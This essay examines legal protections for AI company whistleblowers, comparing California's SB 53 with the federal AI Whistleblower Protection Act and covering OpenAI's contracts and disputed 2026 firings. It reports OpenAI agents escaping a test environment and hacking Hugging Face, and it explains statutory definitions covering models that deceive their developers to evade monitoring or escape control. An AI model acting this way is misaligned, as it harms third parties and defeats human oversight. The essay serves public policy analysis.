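# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees as common ground between AI safety, open-source and civil-liberties groups

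## Why did AI employees need new protection?

Whistleblower protections for AI employees are laws that stop AI companies from punishing workers who report danger or wrongdoing inside the company. Two US measures from 2025 address the subject directly. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, on 15 May 2025. It was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

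Other attempts to regulate powerful AI models have set AI safety groups against open-source developers and civil-liberties groups. The whistleblower provisions seem to have drawn much less of this opposition, so they may be common ground. But an organisation's silence on a bill doesn't establish its support, since its staff may not have had time to read the bill.

### What a whistleblower law does

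A whistleblower is a worker who reports danger or wrongdoing at an employer to someone able to act on it. Retaliation is harm the employer does to the worker because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion or threats. A whistleblower statute must specify who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what a worker can recover if the employer retaliates. A report must meet all of the statute's conditions to be protected, so an engineer who takes an accurate warning about a covered danger to a newspaper may have no claim if the statute covers only reports to managers and government agencies.

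California's general rule, Labor Code section 1102.5, for example, applies to almost every private and public employer in the state, large or small, and covers reports of suspected violations of almost any law, according to the law firm Work Lawyers' guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*. In one case in SCOCAL, a Stanford collection of California Supreme Court decisions, a club owner threatened to report a worker to immigration authorities and fired her. The state's Labor Commissioner sued under the section.

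California law protects workers who report a suspected breach of a statute or regulation, even if they are mistaken, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the information shows one. Employers also may not retaliate against someone because they expect that person to report, according to CalChamber's *whistleblower protections*. Workers may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, according to Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024). An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the worker and pay lost wages, according to Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, and Shouse Law Group puts the civil fine at up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation.

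### Where the older laws stop

The main problem for AI workers is that Section 1102.5 protects reports only when the employee suspects an illegal act. A researcher may conclude that a model could help someone build a weapon, or that the company is testing it carelessly, without being able to name a law that anyone has broken.

In 2024 OpenAI employees told the press that the company had rushed the testing of its GPT-4 Omni model. Sophie Luskin, a technology-policy researcher at Princeton, cites this in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* as an example of a failure to follow internal safety protocols, which are not statutes. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who in 2024 told the Federal Trade Commission and the company's board that an image generator was producing violent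 content alongside images of children. Both recipients would qualify under section 1102.5, but it is much less clear whether he could have pointed to a broken law.

A more serious example is the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats later sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Drawing on New York Times reporting, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing, and that the executives had replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Poor monitoring probably isn't a crime before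 anything has gone wrong, even though breaking into another company's computers may well be. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who advocate stronger legislation, think it unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen the breach and told a government body.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April, observed that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate large models without inside information. A regulator may not know what to ask if the employees who understand a model stay silent.

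Federal law doesn't fill the gap, because Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry at a time. Luskin's list of these laws starts with nuclear energy in 1978 and includes airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. AI workers have no equivalent, Schweller (2025) reported in *Congress Introduces "Urgently Needed" AI Whistleblower Bill* on the day Grassley introduced his bill. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 has a standard that would suit them, since it covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even when nobody has broken a law, but the Act applies only to federal civil servants.

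The Dodd-Frank Act, the Wall Street law, comes closest to being useful. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an AI employee can invoke it when a company that is publicly traded or registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission violates securities law in deploying or marketing its technology or in seeking investors for it. An engineer who learns that such a company lied to investors about its safety tests may therefore have something to report under the law, but knowing that the model is dangerous is not enough if investors have been told nothing false.

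According to Sayidali and colleagues, most US states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception. The British government is now consulting on whether the types of wrongdoing listed in its whistleblowing law cover AI risks (Withers, *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law*, 2026).

These limits are easy to overstate. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the law was broken, and section 1102.5 covers more whenever a legislature passes an AI law, because employees can then report breaches of the new duties. But AI companies were training powerful models well before such duties existed.

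### OpenAI's agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI's contracts drew attention to the legal gap, which might otherwise have stayed a matter for specialists. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and risking their vested equity (the stake they had already earned). Altman said the provision embarrassed him and that OpenAI had removed it from recent exit papers, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

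Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to build human-level AI responsibly, and he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues estimate that he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing. They say the company backed down because of press coverage, not because of any law.

Jacob Hilton, another former employee, pointed out that OpenAI's sign-on agreements had also historically threatened the vested equity of anyone the company fired for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. Even without the exit terms, he wrote, staff might fear that the company would fire them and sue for damages (InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* quotes his thread).

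On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and eleven others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

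The signatories asked the companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and never to punish such criticism through vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise such concerns in public too, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

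The last of these goes much further than section 1102.5, which does not protect a worker who goes straight to the public. The signatories accepted that people should first use a proper anonymous channel once one existed. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, but this reply did not commit it to any of the four.

A month later, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and Grassley's office obtained the letter. According to Luskin, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities, and made workers give up government whistleblower rewards. This was the part of the dispute that existing law could address, because the whistleblowers alleged that the agreements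 themselves were illegal. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Grassley raised the agreements in a letter to Altman and introduced the federal bill the following spring.

OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offered few specific guarantees and sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them.

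Some AI employees still had contracts like this in 2026. In October, a research scientist who had just left Google DeepMind posted a clause from his 2024 agreement that banned criticism of the company for life, and colleagues in Britain found it in their own contracts. British law already voids any term that would stop a protected disclosure, but one employee told The Washington Post that the clause would still frighten people. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Google said it would not enforce the clause against employees who leave and had dropped the lifetime element for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged.

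### The disputed dismissals of 2026

Two sets of dismissals at OpenAI kept the subject in the news. In both, the company and the people it dismissed disagree about the reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said that her objections played no part in the decision and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who describe the case, say that almost nobody could prove retaliation on such facts.

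The other case is better documented. Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its models' internal design. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

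OpenAI maintains that the researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that safety concerns played no part. Its 9 October statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), also claimed a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. The company has called Signal an unapproved channel but said that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

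The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and gave him a proposal stripped of company secrets. Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, conducted the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a republished NPR report. Wang says the stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she reported it herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to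 reporters.

The public evidence does not show who is right. On 29 October the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, were still asking OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and they gave the company until 13 November to answer.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote that California protects disclosures to government or inside the company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him and agrees that the researchers likely would not qualify for protection. Bullock was writing before the researchers gave their side, and he reserved judgment on whether the firings were fair.

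The three also raised concerns internally, a channel that section 1102.5 does recognise. Korbak argued that METR would get too little access. Balesni presented a board member and a senior executive with his proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from humans. Neither was obviously reporting a crime, so they would still face section 1102.5's limits on what a worker may report.

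### Three constituencies

AI safety groups want to reduce the chance that advanced systems cause mass harm or escape human control. Two of the three sponsors of SB 53, Encode and Secure AI Project, are AI safety groups. Such groups tend to value insiders because they doubt that companies will volunteer bad news. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff should object loudly and sometimes quit and speak in public, because there often won't be time to wait for legislation.

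Open-source developers publish software, and increasingly AI models, for anyone to use and change. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can watch for misuse, refuse requests and switch the model off. If it publishes the weights, anyone with the right hardware can run the model privately or retrain it, and the company cannot recall the copies. A model released this way is called open-weight, whether or not its data and code are also released.

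That is why rules about release cause such bitter arguments. A requirement to be able to shut a model down is expensive for a company that sells access to it, and impossible to meet once the model is on thousands of other people's machines. Liability for what others do with modified copies could stop small developers from publishing at all. Safety groups reply that a release nobody can undo deserves more caution, especially when users can remove the safeguards with further training. Open-source developers answer that published models let outsiders check a company's claims and keep a few firms from owning the technology. They often doubt the danger as well. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent advocate of open models, called the worriers "doomers" with "an extremely distorted view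 of reality". Much of this dispute peaked over SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Civil-liberties groups are concerned with free expression, privacy and the limits of state power. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is the best known of those working on technology, and Oakland Privacy is a smaller local example. Many of them regard publishing code as a form of speech, so they tend to oppose rules restricting its release. They also distrust corporate secrecy, so they do not side with the AI companies either.

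The three labels are approximate. Many researchers both publish open models and worry about AI catastrophe, and SB 53's remaining sponsor, Economic Security California Action, is an economic-policy group that fits none of them.

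## What does California's SB 53 protect?

SB 53 widens what AI workers can report. It makes some unsafe conduct by AI companies illegal, so any of their employees can report it under section 1102.5. It also lets some employees report a danger when nobody has broken a law. The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, gives the full text.

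### Who may report, and what

The rules apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The ban on retaliation covers all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, but a few duties apply only to large ones, which had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates', in the preceding calendar year. Because the rules are part of the Labor Code, they protect only people whose employment contracts fall under California law, as LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

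The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The chapter lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death, injury or property loss results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- people lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
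- a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list describes the employee's job. She can report before any of these things has happened, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a danger or a breach of the act.

The danger must be a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is close to the standard that protects federal civil servants. But SB 53 adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a foundation model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three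 things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

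A covered employee may also report a breach of the act's transparency rules, which are in the Business and Professions Code. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" setting out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

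The duty to comply matters a lot for whistleblowers because a large frontier developer now breaks state law if it rushes or skips a test that its framework promises, as employees accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-4 Omni.

Employees who do not work on risk can report these breaches too, because section 1107.1 expressly preserves their rights under section 1102.5. But neither section gives them a right to report a danger that does not involve a breach of the law.

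### Where a report may go

A covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not list journalists, nonprofits or the general public as recipients.

The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share an employee's report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but they do not have to consider whether sharing the report could expose the employee. Members of the public cannot obtain the report through a public-records request.

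### Contracts, notices and the internal channel

A frontier developer may not adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. It also may not sign a contract that stops an employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. The approval requirement that whistleblowers said was in OpenAI's agreements would be unlawful to the extent that it blocked a protected report. But SB 53 probably wouldn't prohibit a promise never to criticise the company in public, since public criticism isn't a protected report.

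Developers must tell covered employees about their rights in one of two ways. They can keep a notice on display at every workplace, give an equivalent notice to new covered employees and send it periodically to those who work remotely. Or they can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure each one acknowledges it.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report dangers and breaches anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that it does not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

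This requirement may not have changed much at the biggest companies. The bill's sponsors told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the requirement would write an emerging industry norm into law. The monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors make it harder for a company to ignore a complaint. But the act requires only that the process be "reasonable", and LawAI worries that a company could assign it to in-house lawyers, as OpenAI did in its 2024 policy.

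### If the company retaliates

A covered employee who sues must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported. The higher standard matters because the company usually holds the records of why it dismissed someone.

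This rule could decide a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang in October 2026. All three were safety researchers, so they were probably covered employees. Their contacts with METR and Redwood would not count as protected reports, but the concerns they raised with managers might, if they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a breach of the act or a catastrophic danger. They would then have to show only that raising the concerns contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI, which denies that safety concerns played any part, would have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway over how they handled information.

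The employee can also ask a superior court for a temporary order while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct will deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for something unrelated to her claim. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her reasonable attorney's fees.

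### One danger, three workers

Suppose internal tests at a large frontier developer in California suggest that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. Executives decide to release the model anyway. A staff safety evaluator, a product engineer and a contractor hired to test the model have all seen the results.

The evaluator is the best protected. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess this sort of risk, and section 1107.1(a)(1) protects her if she reports the danger to her manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority. She doesn't have to identify a law that the company is breaking.

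The engineer, who builds the app that customers will use, is probably not a covered employee. If the company's framework commits it to extra safeguards for a model this capable and it has skipped them, section 1102.5 protects him when he reports the breach to a manager or a government agency. If the framework contains no such commitment and the company has not misled anyone, neither section protects him, even though he has seen the same results as the evaluator. He could pass his concerns to her so that she can report them, but section 1107.1 would not protect him for telling her.

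He might still have a claim under judge-made law, because California courts allow employees to sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that this rule gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's thresholds, but finds it unclear whether the act preserves such claims. It probably does, because it makes its remedies cumulative with those under "all other laws of this state".

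Neither section protects the contractor, because both cover only employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that she is really an employee, but that is a weak argument to rely on when deciding whether to risk a contract. Excluding contractors is also strange, because companies often hire outsiders specifically to look for dangers of this kind.

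### How the text changed

An earlier draft would have protected the contractor. SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the transparency duties that now take up most of the act came later. The March 2025 draft is in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), and the July draft is in an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

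| | March 2025 | July 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers bound | Developers whose training compute for one model cost at least $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue |
| Employees who may report a danger | All | All | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Contractors | Firms working on risk, and their managers | Contractors, freelancers and agency staff working on risk | None |
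| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Cyberattacks that count | Any | Those a model conducts or assists | Those with no meaningful human oversight |
| Breaches employees may report | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any breach of the transparency duties | Any breach of the transparency duties |
| Contracts that silence staff | Not mentioned | Banned | Banned |
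| Who must run an anonymous channel | Every developer bound | Every developer bound | Only those with revenue over $500 million |

The March draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers who dealt with risk, but it defined a contractor as a firm together with its responsible managers, which left unclear whether individual freelancers were covered. The July draft fixed this by naming independent contractors, freelancers, people supplied by labour contractors and board members.

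That draft also had a clause for outside firms that assess catastrophic risk. A developer could not use a contract to prevent such a firm, or its employees, from reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. Unlike the clause for employees, it did not mention retaliation, so a developer that disliked a report could perhaps still have stopped hiring the firm.

The Assembly then changed the draft on the floor, enough for the Privacy Committee to hold another hearing on 11 September, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee's September analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments made "to address opposition concerns". As a result, according to the analysis, red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors from outside the company have no protection.

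Some amendments strengthened the bill. Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 made more dangers reportable, and dropping the revenue test from the ban on retaliation extended it to smaller companies that train very large models. But the amendments removed more protection than they added. The July version would have protected any employee of a large developer who reported a catastrophic risk, while the September version covered only employees with risk-related jobs.

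### What the Governor's experts had recommended

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025, and both of the Privacy Committee's analyses quote the report's passage on whistleblowers.

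The group identified the same gap in existing law as the Right to Warn signatories did, and gave the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol. It suggested that policymakers "may consider" protecting reports about a wider range of activities, and might borrow the idea of "good faith" reporting from fields such as cybersecurity.

This is a mild recommendation. In the quoted passage, the group didn't propose a casualty threshold or say which workers a law should cover, so supporters of either a broad or a narrow law could cite it.

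SB 53 handles the group's example well because it requires large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks. But the act applies the "good faith" standard only to the anonymous internal channel. An employee is protected from retaliation only if her belief is sincere and she has reasonable cause for it.

LawAI points out that this mismatch can leave a covered employee unprotected even when she uses the anonymous channel as the act intends. Suppose she reports in good faith, but her evidence is too thin to count as reasonable cause. If the company identifies and punishes her, she has no claim under section 1107.1. The act doesn't forbid the company from trying to identify her, and LawAI thinks companies often could, because so few employees qualify to use the channel.

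### Is the law too narrow?

LawAI and Luskin both think the act protects too few people and too few reports, but LawAI is more positive overall. It regards the new reportable breaches as the act's major success, because employees can now tell the authorities when a company has misdescribed its safety work or failed to report an incident. It also expects the act to give companies that report an incident a reason to tell their staff, who might otherwise reasonably suspect that the incident had gone unreported and go to the Attorney General themselves.

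SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Its ban on false statements about complying with a framework applies only to large frontier developers. LawAI slightly understates the act by describing the ban on false statements as applying to large frontier developers.

The definition of a covered employee is a more serious problem. LawAI argues that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights that lead to property loss count as a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The text supports LawAI's point about security staff, since the Labor Code chapter counts weight thefts that cause only property loss, whereas companies must report weight thefts to the state only if someone dies or is injured. LawAI thinks that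 most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide, and employees may need to choose whether to report before it does.

Luskin makes the same complaint about coverage, but some of her other criticisms don't fit the text. She objects that employees should not have to wait for "dramatic occurrences" such as deaths before they can report concerns. The act doesn't require this, because its list of critical safety incidents only determines whose job is covered. She also leaves out the fourth kind of incident, a model deceiving its developer, which requires no injury or damage. She says the act protects employees who "warn the public", which it does not do. She also asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must be California's, because the act has this official report to the state Legislature and the Governor.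 The federal one would count as a federal authority anyway.

Her criticism of the harm threshold is stronger, and LawAI shares it. Read literally, the act gives no protection to an employee who expects a model to kill 49 people, unless the company is also breaching one of its duties. LawAI knows of no precedent for such a threshold and contrasts it with New York law, which covers significant harm to even one person. An employee who sees an early warning sign usually can't estimate how many people might die. The act also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes cases such as a model whose bad advice kills hundreds of people one at a time.

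In defence of the threshold, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a danger of this size exists. A concern about a model that helps with biological weapons would presumably meet that test easily, but a concern about cyberattacks would have more difficulty. The two OpenAI employees who, according to House Democrats, warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had a concern close to the act's definition. But to claim protection for reporting a danger, they would have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 casualties. They might have done better to argue that OpenAI was breaching its framework, which has to cover the risk of models getting around oversight when the company uses them internally.

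LawAI also says that the act excludes any cyberattack that a human directs, but that reading may be too broad. The test is whether the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and someone could order an attack and then leave the model to carry it out alone. A court could decide such a case either way.

Luskin also criticises the exclusion of lawful federal activity, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but injured people. The act does contain this exclusion, and another clause goes further by making the act inapplicable where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. An employee on a military contract may therefore have less protection than a colleague on a consumer product.

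### Remedies and confidentiality

The chapter mentions injunctions and attorney's fees but not back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and it sets no deadline for bringing a claim. Luskin expects companies to litigate over these gaps. LawAI assumes that a whistleblower who sues could recover damages. That assumption is reasonable, because the act is clearly written with employee lawsuits in mind and preserves employees' remedies under other laws, but the chapter does not settle whether damages are available. Luskin also notes that the act does not stop companies from requiring arbitration, so an employee's contract might require her to take her claim to a private arbitrator.

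LawAI puts the maximum state fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The civil penalty of up to $1 million applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, but it does not cover retaliation. The risk of a lawsuit, which might also make internal documents public, is probably a better deterrent.

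When a covered employee uses the hotline that SB 53 opens to them, the Attorney General, or the agency that takes up the call, must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Privacy Committee's summary of existing law. Both critics miss this rule. LawAI writes that the external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality, and Luskin found only a limited mention of the subject. They are right about later stages, because the act contains no comparable requirement after the initial review.

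It is also unclear what the authorities would do with a report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A covered employee could therefore be protected from retaliation for reporting a serious danger, but report it to an official with no power to stop it. Both critics doubt that "a federal authority" includes a member of Congress, who could at least ask questions in public.

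### The law in operation

There is little public evidence of how the chapter works in practice. LawAI's analysis, written in early 2026, discusses no reports or lawsuits under the chapter, but that means little by itself because the law was only weeks old and successful reports may never become public.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets.

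These figures will be incomplete. The Attorney General doesn't have to count complaints that employees make to their managers or through a company's anonymous channel, reports to federal authorities, or reports from employees who rely on section 1102.5. The act also doesn't require a count of retaliation claims. A low number in the first report could mean that employees saw few dangers, that companies dealt with complaints internally, or that employees were afraid to report.

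## What would the federal bill protect?

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, would protect more workers than SB 53, in every state, and let them report more kinds of danger. The bill is also simpler, at ten pages, and deals only with retaliation. It wouldn't make AI companies publish safety documents, report incidents or set up an internal channel for complaints.

### What a worker could report

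A protected report must concern either an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is a security failure or lapse that could let any person, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Nobody needs to have stolen anything yet. Technology is emerging if its performance, complexity or autonomy matches or exceeds what people generally consider state of the art at the time of the lapse. An engineer who finds that outsiders could copy the weights of her company's newest model would have something to report, but she probably wouldn't if the model were three years old, at least under this heading.

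The term "AI violation" has two parts. The first is any violation of federal law, including regulations, "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. This would cover a lender whose model discriminates illegally, or a company that lies to investors about its AI product. Read literally, it would also cover tax fraud that a company commits while developing a model, although a court might require a closer connection. It doesn't cover violations of state law. A developer that ignores its published safety framework breaks SB 53, but the first part would cover an employee's report of this only if the same conduct also breaks a federal law.

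The second part addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter. It covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The wording is close to the standard that already protects federal civil servants, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. An employee could report that they expect a model to kill 49 people, or that their company is ignoring a chatbot that harms its users one at a time.

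According to House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach. They would have had a better claim under the federal bill than under SB 53, because they wouldn't have needed to expect a billion dollars of damage. They would have had to show reasonable grounds for thinking that the danger was substantial and specific, and that the reply they got, that testing had to move fast, was not an appropriate response.

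The second limb has a weakness, though, because it counts only the failure to respond to a danger as a violation. Suppose an evaluator discovers a dangerous capability on Monday and tells her manager at once, and the company fires her on Tuesday. The company could argue that nobody had yet failed to respond when she spoke up, so she had reported a danger but not a violation. A court might well reject this argument, because it would give the first person to raise an alarm less protection than the second. SB 53 avoids the problem by protecting reports of the danger itself.

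Skipping a safety test that the company's own policy requires isn't automatically a violation either, and Luskin wants Congress to change that. The employees who said OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni would have had to argue that the rush was a failure to respond to a specific danger, which is hard to do when the test is meant to find out whether there is a danger.

The bill protects workers who reasonably believe that the conduct they report is a vulnerability or a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. Luskin calls this a good-faith test, but the bill's text is stricter, since an honest but baseless suspicion wouldn't be reasonable.

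The bill's definition of AI is very broad. It lists five alternatives, including systems that learn from data, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or planning, and "a set of techniques, including machine learning". There is an exclusion for common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors and map navigation. But the exclusion is in the definition of "artificial system", a term that the "set of techniques" alternative doesn't use, so someone working on a word processor's AI features could argue that the bill still covers her. A popular chatbot probably isn't excluded, because the AI is the product rather than a component of one.

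### Who could report, and to whom

A "covered individual" is a current or former employee or independent contractor, whatever their job. In the example of the model that could help someone make a pathogen, the bill would cover the safety evaluator, the product engineer and the contractor who tests the model. An employer is anyone in business who pays a covered individual for work. The bill sets no minimum size, revenue or training compute for employers.

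This definition might leave out some outside testers. An AI company that hires a freelancer and pays her directly is her employer under the bill. But if it hires a testing firm, the firm pays the staff, and the AI company may not count as their employer. The firm couldn't punish a tester for reporting what she found, but the AI company might be able to stop hiring the firm or insist that she leave the project.

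The bill protects reports to:

- the Attorney General or the appropriate regulatory official;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor;
- anyone else working for the employer who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or stop the misconduct, or take other action to address it.

The bill also protects people who start, testify in or help with an investigation by one of these agencies, the Justice Department or Congress. Luskin takes the agencies to be federal, but the bill's text doesn't limit them to federal agencies, so a report to California's Attorney General might qualify as a report to a law enforcement agency.

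The bill does not cover disclosures to journalists, nonprofits or the general public. It would not have protected the Right to Warn letter, and it would not protect an OpenAI researcher for discussing a danger with METR or Redwood. In this respect it goes no further than SB 53.

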